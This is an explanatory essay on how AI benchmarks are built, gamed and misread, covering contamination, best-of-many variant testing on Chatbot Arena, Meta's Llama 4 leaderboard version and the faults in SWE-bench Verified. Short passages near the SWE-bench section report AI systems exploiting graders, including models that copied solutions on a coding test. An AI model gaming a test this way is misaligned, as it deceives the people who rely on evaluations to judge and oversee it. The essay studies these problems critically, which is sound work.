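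Zhang and colleagues found that, after equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across their 24 benchmarks, and that it rose with the amount of computing used to train the models. The factor might be a general ability to reason, a larger store of knowledge or skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which most of the benchmarks used. All three could grow with computing power and would produce a stable ranking, so the results don't show what the factor represents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the same kinds of evidence for construct validity that they need for any single score.

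Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that much of the quarrel over benchmarks comes from confusing the order of the models, the level of their scores and the construct the test is meant to measure. Defenders point to the ImageNet replication, where the order stayed the same. Critics usually object when people treat a score as proof that a system is ready for use, because such proof also requires the level and the construct to be right. Koyejo also warns that the replication shows only that an order can hold under one kind of change, a new and somewhat harder test of the same task.

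Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not be enough for the hospital. Model A might beat B on every new set of medical questions, but it still got 40 of the 100 emergency questions wrong, and the hospital can't judge from its place at the top of the leaderboard whether it is good enough to advise patients.

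## Why results that can be acted on are preferred to valid ones

The hospital can consult the leaderboard today for free. To find out whether model A is good enough to advise patients, it could instead ask doctors to sit in on several hundred consultations and check later what happened to the patients. That might take a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

Benchmarking can put actionability ahead of validity, as Orr and Kang charge, even if nobody prefers bad measurements. Suppose one team publishes the multiple-choice medical test and another publishes a test that doctors have to grade. Developers can run the first every night, so it soon appears in dozens of papers, and later papers have to use it too. The second may be the better measure, but few teams can afford it, and a score is not much use without others to compare it with. After a few years the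 first test is the standard, although everybody made a reasonable choice.

A lack of resources can also reduce a test's validity while people are still building it. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, including a team that had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture. Most of the people filmed were students from the team's own department, and only a quarter were women. The team knew this was a weakness but lacked the resources to recruit more widely. An existing program for detecting body posture did worse on the women in the films than on the men.

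### What four kinds of user need

Salaudeen and colleagues treat content, criterion and other evidence separately instead of grouping it all under construct validity, so we can ask which kinds a particular user can do without.

A developer choosing between two ways of training a model needs a test that is fast, cheap and automatic. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks throughout a model's development to check its progress often. This favours multiple-choice questions, which Bean and colleagues describe as easy to score but open to gaming and rarely like real use. Free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to mark. The test must also be hard enough for scores to keep rising, which rules out saturated ones. The developer doesn't need evidence that a score of 84% reflects how the model would perform in a clinic,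 as long as the better version usually scores higher. If it doesn't, Koyejo points out, the usual result is a wasted round of training, and the loss falls on the people who took the risk.

Managers and funders have to compare projects they may not be able to judge for themselves, as DARPA's managers did, so they want one number that anyone can follow. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed a data scientist working on content moderation who reported the F₁ score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, with recall *R*, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags:

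F₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

An abuse-detection system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F₁ score of 0.72, and so does one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first misses 40% of abusive posts, while 40% of the posts the second flags are not abusive. A manager who sees only the F₁ scores can't choose between these errors, or even know that there is a choice. Managers don't need a theory of what the score measures, but they do need criterion evidence that it is related to something the organisation wants, and they don't always ask for it. A designer of voice systems for cars told van der Maden and colleagues that, early in a project, user studies matter only insofar as they help the project compete for funding inside the company.

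Buyers need to know whether a model will do their own work at a price they can pay. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models, a similar decision but with less at stake than in a hospital. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and seven wanted leaderboards to show costs. Sadeghi and colleagues call it a paradox that all eight distrusted leaderboards and still used them. That seems overstated, since five had barely heard of leaderboards and only three described using one as a filter, including one who wanted to "limit my search space". Using a ranking they distrust isn't much of a paradox either, because buyers can cut fifty models down to five with any ranking that separates strong models from weak ones, which rankings often do well. For the final choice, buyers need criterion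 evidence from their own tasks, which seven of the researchers got by trying the models themselves.

A publicist launching a model needs a score that beats a rival's on a test whose name sounds important. If readers take the name at face value, the publicist doesn't need evidence that the test is valid. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, call benchmarks an important lever for marketing. They argue that measurement quality alone can't explain the authority of benchmarks, because companies still use them to promote models after years of well-known criticism.

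### What people say they do with the scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked people who had used benchmarks, or had decided against using them, what decisions they made with them. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States by video, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included professors, PhD students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

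All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about what a better score was good for. In research, a better score counted as success in itself. The leader of one AI team said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and a PhD student said the aim in academia was "to just push the number higher". People working on products used scores mostly to notice when something had gone wrong. One software developer had never seen anybody launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests for a company got nervous when colleagues said that a score made a model fit to launch. Several product teams wrote their own tests based on what their users did, and others had people try the system by hand. The policy researchers needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms, which they couldn't learn by comparing it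 with last year's model.

Low scores also influenced decisions more than high ones. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a good result alone seldom got a model released. This is partly reasonable, because a model that fails simple medical questions is unlikely to handle a consultation well, but one that passes them may still handle it badly.

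The venture capitalist found benchmarks a poor guide to whether a startup would succeed, and said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". This is only one investor's view, but it suggests that some funders no longer trust the benchmark results meant to persuade them.

Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts, nearly all were men, and few had given up benchmarks altogether. Their results do suggest that the argument about actionability has a limit, because people who would have to deal with a faulty product's users wanted more than a convenient number, and some paid for something better. The preference for convenient numbers was strongest in research, where a higher score could be enough to get a paper accepted.

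Even people who build public benchmarks may not rely on them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Those working in companies said that for real decisions they used usage records, user complaints and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). These methods can keep up with changes in how people use a product, but outsiders can rarely check the results. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. Another had meant to, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anybody was using it. With only five participants, mostly from the researchers' own networks, the study points to a possible problem but can't show how large it is.

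### When the results don't help either

Convenient numbers can be hard to act on. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on language models that other companies had trained. None used large public benchmark suites to evaluate a product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. The interviewees preferred informal trials, comments from users and advice from specialists. Yet 17 of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

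In one case, a young Black woman who tested a chatbot said that it seemed patronising. The developers hadn't found it so, but they accepted that it came across that way to her. Her feedback was good evidence of a problem but didn't identify the cause, so they didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona, the length of its answers or the way it conducted the conversation.

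Another team had the opposite difficulty. It had a single, simple score, but no decision depended on it. Its designers, engineers and managers had discovered that they meant different things by "quality". They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is based on the documents a customer has supplied, because the product managers understood it and people objected to it least. When someone asked what they would do if the score came out at 0.5, nobody could answer. Nor would anyone say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product.

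Product teams can make results easier to act on by deciding in advance what they would do in response to each possible result. A low score is still hard to act on when any of several connected parts could be at fault, and finding the cause may take a new set of tests.

### What developers advertise

Publicists can act on a result just by publishing it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which results they publish by recording every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. The study used press releases and company blogs, but not research papers or the more technical documents known as model cards. Of the 139 releases, 112 featured at least one benchmark, and 231 different benchmarks appeared in total.

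Most of the benchmarks appeared in very few places:

| Number featuring a benchmark | Share of benchmarks, counting developers | Share of benchmarks, counting releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| More than 5 | 7.3% | 21.2% |

In the announcements analysed, 63.2% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16.0%.

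Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai called it a test of reasoning in some of their announcements. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba's labels included "post-training" and "text". To compare the labels, Baack and colleagues sorted all 231 benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. One of the three sorted them and the other two reviewed the results, so some categories are debatable, but readers can easily check the different labels for LiveCodeBench.

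The benchmarks that many developers did share were often vague about what they measured. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. None of the papers clearly explained the difference between knowledge and reasoning. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", an AI system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. GPQA had the narrower aim of providing hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise systems whose answers even experts struggle to check.

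Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". They reason that if developers mainly wanted to let readers compare models, they would report the same tests under the same names. Instead, developers choose different tests, change the names and favour tests that suggest progress towards human-level AI. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or with security problems such as prompt injection, where text hidden in a document or web page gives a model unwanted instructions. Developers usually put such results in model cards, which fewer people read. Developers also made or helped make 36 of the benchmarks that they used to test their own models.

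### Marketing, or new tests and different products?

The figure of 63.2% is weaker evidence that models are hard to compare than it looks, because it gives a test that one company mentioned once the same weight as AIME. Suppose two companies each report ten tests, five of which are the same. Together they used 15 tests, and 10 of those, or 67%, were reported by only one company. Yet readers can compare the two models on half of the tests each company reported. The low figures for the most popular tests are better evidence that comparison is difficult, since even AIME was missing from more than half of the announcements.

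Some of this variety has innocent explanations. The releases included models that produce pictures, sound or video, and a mathematics test would not suit a video generator. Developers also have good reason to move on from older tests. Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and others, which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' collection, 28.1% came out in 2025 itself. A test published in October could not have appeared in a March announcement, and a single year of data can't show whether other developers adopted it later.

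The same problem affects Baack and colleagues' inference that criticism has little effect on a test's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after that. But the test was new that year and its use was growing, so most of the mentions would probably have come in the second half of the year anyway. Developers kept using the test after the criticism, though it may have deterred some.

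The changing labels are the best evidence for the marketing explanation, because neither saturation nor differences between products can easily explain them. Some of the labels are defensible, since a programming test does require reasoning, but LiveCodeBench did not become a measure of cost-efficiency when xAI had a cheaper model to sell.

It is harder to show that developers hide bad results. Imagine two equally good models and 20 equally relevant tests. By luck, each model will come out ahead on about ten. If each developer publishes only the tests its own model won, both announcements will show a clean sweep, and every number in them will be correct. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need the results that developers left out, and Baack and colleagues had only the announcements. They show that developers select what they report, but not that they select by score. (Testing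 several private versions of a model and publishing only the best one's score is a separate practice.)

### What a result is worth if nobody can use it

Defenders of convenient tests can reply that a valid result also fails if nobody can use it. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim sets three requirements for a useful evaluation. It must report exactly what the testers did, how they did it and what they found. It must give context, such as what has changed since the last version and whether the evaluation validly measures what it is meant to measure. It must also be actionable, since he writes that information that changes nobody's behaviour is "in a formal sense valueless".

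The formal sense comes from decision theory, in which the value of a piece of information is the average gain from being able to choose after seeing it. Suppose that using model A would be worth 10 to the hospital if the model is good and would cost it 30 if the model is bad, and that the chance of its being good is 80%. Using it without further tests is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

on average. With a perfect test, the hospital would use the model only if it was good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the test adds 6. But if the managers have already promised to use model A whatever happens, even a perfect test adds nothing.

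The same calculation shows why actionability isn't enough, because acting on an invalid result can be worse than ignoring a valid one. Suppose the test is no better than a coin toss, but the hospital trusts it and uses the model only if the model passes. The hospital will then use the model half the time and gain 1 on average, when it would have gained 2 without a test.

Manheim thinks even bad evaluations give some information, especially when the recipients understand what the testers evaluated. That understanding matters because the hospital in the example loses money only by trusting a coin toss. He thinks policymakers would do worse with no evidence, which is the usual alternative. His second requirement also includes validity, so his list doesn't put actionability above it.

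### When the two aims conflict

For many decisions, actionability and validity go together. People who built speech recognisers told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks worked well for them. Their metric, which counts the words a system gets wrong, is quick to calculate and close to what users care about. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed advice on benchmarking in fields from transistor design to bioinformatics, and found that common criteria for a good benchmark included both validity and usefulness in real applications.

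Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that validity also depends on the claim a score has to support. A developer may properly use the medical test to choose between two training methods. Problems arise when a publicist presents the same score as proof of medical skill and a hospital relies on it. Koyejo describes this as moving a number into a new use without showing that it is valid for that use. On this view, a cheap test can be good enough for its original purpose, and much of the harm comes from using its score for another.

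Money causes a more direct conflict, because grading real consultations will always cost more than marking multiple-choice answers. Developers can reduce this conflict by running the multiple-choice test every night and paying doctors to grade a sample of consultations every few months. As long as both rank the models in the same order, the cheaper test is a reasonable way to choose between models. If the rankings start to differ, the developers need a new cheap test.

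A scientist who built safety tests told Hardy and colleagues that he rarely reports just one number, because one score often goes up as another goes down. This annoys developers, who "just want a single number to optimize". To give them one, he would have to decide for them how much of one kind of safety is worth losing to gain another.

Manheim thinks some conflicts are unavoidable. Developers who have used a test to train a model can't also use it to prove how good the model is. And auditors can't keep their questions secret from developers without also keeping them secret from the public.

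## How competition changes the scores

The conflict Manheim sees between training on a test and using it as proof is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) quotes this and gives the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

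Better models usually get higher benchmark scores. Suppose model B's developer wants to close the 2-point gap with model A on the medical test. The company could teach B more medicine. It could also train B on the test questions, train it on thousands of very similar questions, test ten versions of B and announce only the best result, or let B search the web when A could not. All five would probably raise B's score, but the last four could do so without making B much better at medicine. Raising a score without a matching gain in what the test should measure is gaming, though some of it happens by accident. The amount each method adds varies widely, and Goodhart's law can't be used to predict it.

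### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can happen without intent to cheat, because developers collect enormous amounts of text and many tests are on the web. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, which are logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the training sets. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and they have since fixed the error.

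Outsiders could find that mistake only because the data was public. With most models, they have to look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can complete a test question from memory. Later stages of training can hide those signs.

Finding a leaked question also doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell and others of two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. But simple exercises are easier to solve and more common online, so some gap would probably exist even if the leaked copies hadn't helped the models.

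Divyansh Singh's *LeakScale* (2026) avoided this problem with an experiment that used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a blank and four possible values for it. The right value came from an arbitrary private list, so a model without access to the list could only guess. Singh then gave two versions of a language model extra training, each on the right values for a different half of the tasks. Comparing the two versions on the same task removes any difference in difficulty.

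Models that had not seen the right value scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 when the tasks used a different database layout or set of commands. These figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the effect depends heavily on the training. Even though each value appeared 64 times in the training data, the models still usually got it wrong. But the results do show that models can still benefit from having seen a leaked question after it has been reworded.

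*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much a developer could gain by cheating outright. A small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six tests of mathematics and science. The same model averaged 53.3% when trained on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of all six tests, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million clean examples. Cheating raised the average by more than half as much as using 80 times the clean data. The gain from cheating varied widely between tests. It was 18 points on the 2025 AIME exam and zero on another mathematics contest. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found suspicious gains in many models. The size of these gains differed between models, so two models with the same score may not deserve the same trust.

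### Near-copies

A developer who deletes every exact copy of a test may still be training on near-copies, which set the same problem in different words. One MBPP item, for example, asks for a program to flatten a nested list, and Olmo's training data contains a different program that does this. To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used software to pick out similar passages and a language model to judge them. They found near-copies of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they tried the filters that leading developers have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, because the filters mostly look for matching strings of text.

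To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, although it had not seen the second half in any form. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, a different test built from mystery stories, didn't improve. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on MuSR but not on related tests. However, Olmo scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

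Training data usually includes far fewer near-copies than this. The researchers estimated a natural rate of about 4 in every 10,000 training items, and at that rate the gain on unseen MuSR items was still 10 to 11 points. But they had found no near-copies of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The result therefore shows how much a typical amount of copying could raise a MuSR score, not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

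Learning from near-copies of test problems is less clearly cheating than learning from the test itself. Any beginner's programming course includes flattening a list, and a model that has practised it can do it, but its MBPP score is not evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems. Some developers may choose look-alike examples on purpose, and Branford and Kraft say people assume this happens with SWE-bench. It is nearly impossible for outsiders to distinguish this from ordinary practice.

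### The best of many tries

A developer can also get a better score without improving the model at all. Suppose a company tests ten variants that are equally good, with a true score of μ, and each measured score contains a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average score of the best variant is

μ + *s* ∫ *z* · 10 φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)⁹ d*z* ≈ μ + 1.54*s*

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*, Φ(*z*)⁹ is the chance that the other nine variants all score lower, and the 10 is there because any of the ten could score highest. The multiplier is 0.56 with two variants, about 2.0 with 27 and about 2.25 with 50, so the first few tries bring most of the benefit.

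This is another case of the winner's curse, but now a single company can produce it at will. The published score is a real test result, so nobody can detect the effect from the score alone. A reader would need to know how many variants the company tried.

### How votes become a rating

The best-known dispute about private variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. There is no answer key, and visitors submit new questions every day.

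Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and video games. Each model *i* has a rating *R*ᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests against each other, while a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. The software searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models can be compared without ever meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The method assumes that preferences are consistent, so if model A beats model B and model B beats model C, model A should also beat model C. It also assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of its performance.

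Choosing the best of several variants breaks the last assumption and inflates the score by an amount that is easy to estimate. For a model that wins about half of *n* votes against well-established opponents, the standard deviation of its rating is roughly 347/√*n*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of ten equally good variants would gain about 17 points by luck after 1,000 votes and about 10 after 3,000. A 17-point lead means winning only 52% of contests, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

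### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could use seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, the leaderboard version was slightly different, and Meta had optimized it "for conversationality".

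The leaderboard's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, promised to test the public version of the model and said they would change their rules.

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was a senior insider but not part of that team. In The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he describes his part in the first Llama model as "very indirect" and says he had none in developing the later ones. His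 remark fits what outsiders already knew about Maverick, but it doesn't establish which of Meta's other published results came from special versions or how much too high they were.

### Private testing on the leaderboard

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena that covered two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. By collecting contests from the site, they found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10, and no university laboratory had tested any. Developers didn't have to publish the results of variants they decided not to release.

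Most of these researchers work at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and used the company's access to run an experiment. They entered the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. Cohere considered two versions of a larger model about equally good, but they got ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

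In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the ratings of 1052 and 1069 each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but a developer that can choose to publish only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many variants, and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65, about six times the noise after 1,000 votes. The simulated variants must therefore differ in quality as well as luck, which means much of the gain is real, because the developer has found a version that voters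 do prefer. Arena's own estimate of the bias was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the rough formula gives. Arena also says the bias shrinks towards zero as people cast new votes.

Willison was disappointed that the operators had avoided what he saw as the main issue. If companies can test dozens of models and hide all the scores but one, the leaderboard rewards gaming. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That is a good answer if the rating is supposed to measure what visitors like, but not if readers take it to measure how capable a model is.

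Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had taken part in 19.2% of the contests and OpenAI's in 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had 29.7% between them and another 41 fully open models had 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two sides were largely counting different things, since Singh and colleagues' two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

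To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model with different amounts of it. Increasing Arena data from none to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The experiment shows that a company could use the data to learn the style of the test, but not how much any company gained on the real leaderboard.

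Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the current rules, adopts some of them:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, as capacity allows |
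| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No equal shares |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments, and the ratings correct for unequal ones |
| List every retired model | A public list of retired models |

The last change matters because the audit found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, but only 47 were on the official list. Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This deals well with luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. In response to cases like Maverick, Arena requires a developer that shows a model there before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one. Outsiders still can't find out how many versions a company tried.

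### Choosing the test set-up

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026, each with a table comparing its model with others. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that the tables gave different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7% in the same two tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's.

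A gap of more than 23 points is larger than any scaffold effect Epoch AI measured, and it may also reflect different versions of the test or different scoring. On AutomationBench, Meta reported much higher scores for its rivals than Anthropic did, so at least in this case the difference didn't come from understating competitors' scores. Marie is more concerned about unequal effort. A company may search for the best tools and settings for its own new model, then copy its rivals' scores from older announcements or public leaderboards. Spending more on computing can also raise a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Readers can usually detect a favourable set-up only if a model appears in two tables or the developer describes the conditions in full.

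Systems can themselves also exploit the grader, by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Testers discover this by reading records of what the systems did. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped a programming test because some models had copied the solutions.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

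SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 Python projects and asked models to fix the code. A fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. Some good fixes failed these tests, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the new set more reliable, and AI developers soon made it a standard part of their announcements.

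Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked others to stop too (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

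They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem didn't mention. One test tried to load a function named "get_annotation", so it rejected any fix that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the test, well above Epoch AI's own earlier estimate of 5–10%, given in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Scores have since passed 90%, so models pass many of the problems the engineers had thought nearly impossible.

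Contamination is one likely reason. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. All three gave details of some official fixes or problem descriptions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

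These faults make each other worse. When a test requires a particular function name, a model that has memorized the official fix will also reproduce the name, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix may fail. OpenAI's questioning shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

OpenAI also had a competitive interest in the test's reputation. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the test's history. OpenAI's evidence is still persuasive, because anyone can check the examples it published and some of them count against its own model. METR's study found the opposite fault, that many of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

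Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In the month OpenAI withdrew its support, Epoch AI upgraded the software and limits it used for the test, and scores rose significantly, so some of the models' earlier failures had come from the test set-up.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the problems were broken. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. Reviewers found that up to 9.4% of the problems had tests lax enough to accept an incomplete fix, so the extra 10 points need not come from contamination.

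### What the countermeasures cost

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI could show readers the function-name problem because the project's code was public. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a private test. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a test on which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing its contents. Secrecy also fails if one competitor has the questions, a concern raised about the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

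Some testers try to publish their questions while keeping them out of training data. They put the questions behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and delete every page containing the test. This keeps the test open and takes almost no effort. But it relies on developers to delete those pages, and a near-copy written by someone else won't contain the string.

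Testers can also keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem first appeared, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. But this makes scores hard to compare over time. A score of 70% on this year's problems may be better or worse than 75% on last year's, and testers can't find out without running the older model again, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes writing new questions by hand as slow and costly, and says researchers have questioned the quality of those that language models write. Rewording old questions would be cheaper, but in the LeakScale experiment most of the contamination effect remained after rewording. New questions also don't stop a company from testing many variants, as Arena shows, even though its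 questions change every day.

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Published scores would come with a record of how people had checked the test, its hidden requirements, what the makers had done about leaks, and how models scored on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published its conclusions about both programming tests but not its verdict on each problem, so others can't recalculate the scores excluding the faulty problems. An audit trail makes a test more open and easier to reproduce, but its main drawback is the labour required. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems means at least 828 reviews, for little more than a quarter of one benchmark. A public list of hidden requirements would also help future models pass the faulty problems.

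For private variants, the audit trail would have to include every attempt, as Singh and colleagues asked. Companies would then have to reveal how their unreleased models performed, which could make them less willing to take part.

Releasing item-level data means publishing each question, the conditions of the test and every model's answer, as well as the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Anyone can use such data to look for questions that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right. These questions often have a mistake in the answer key. Readers can also calculate the paired margins of error that Miller recommends.

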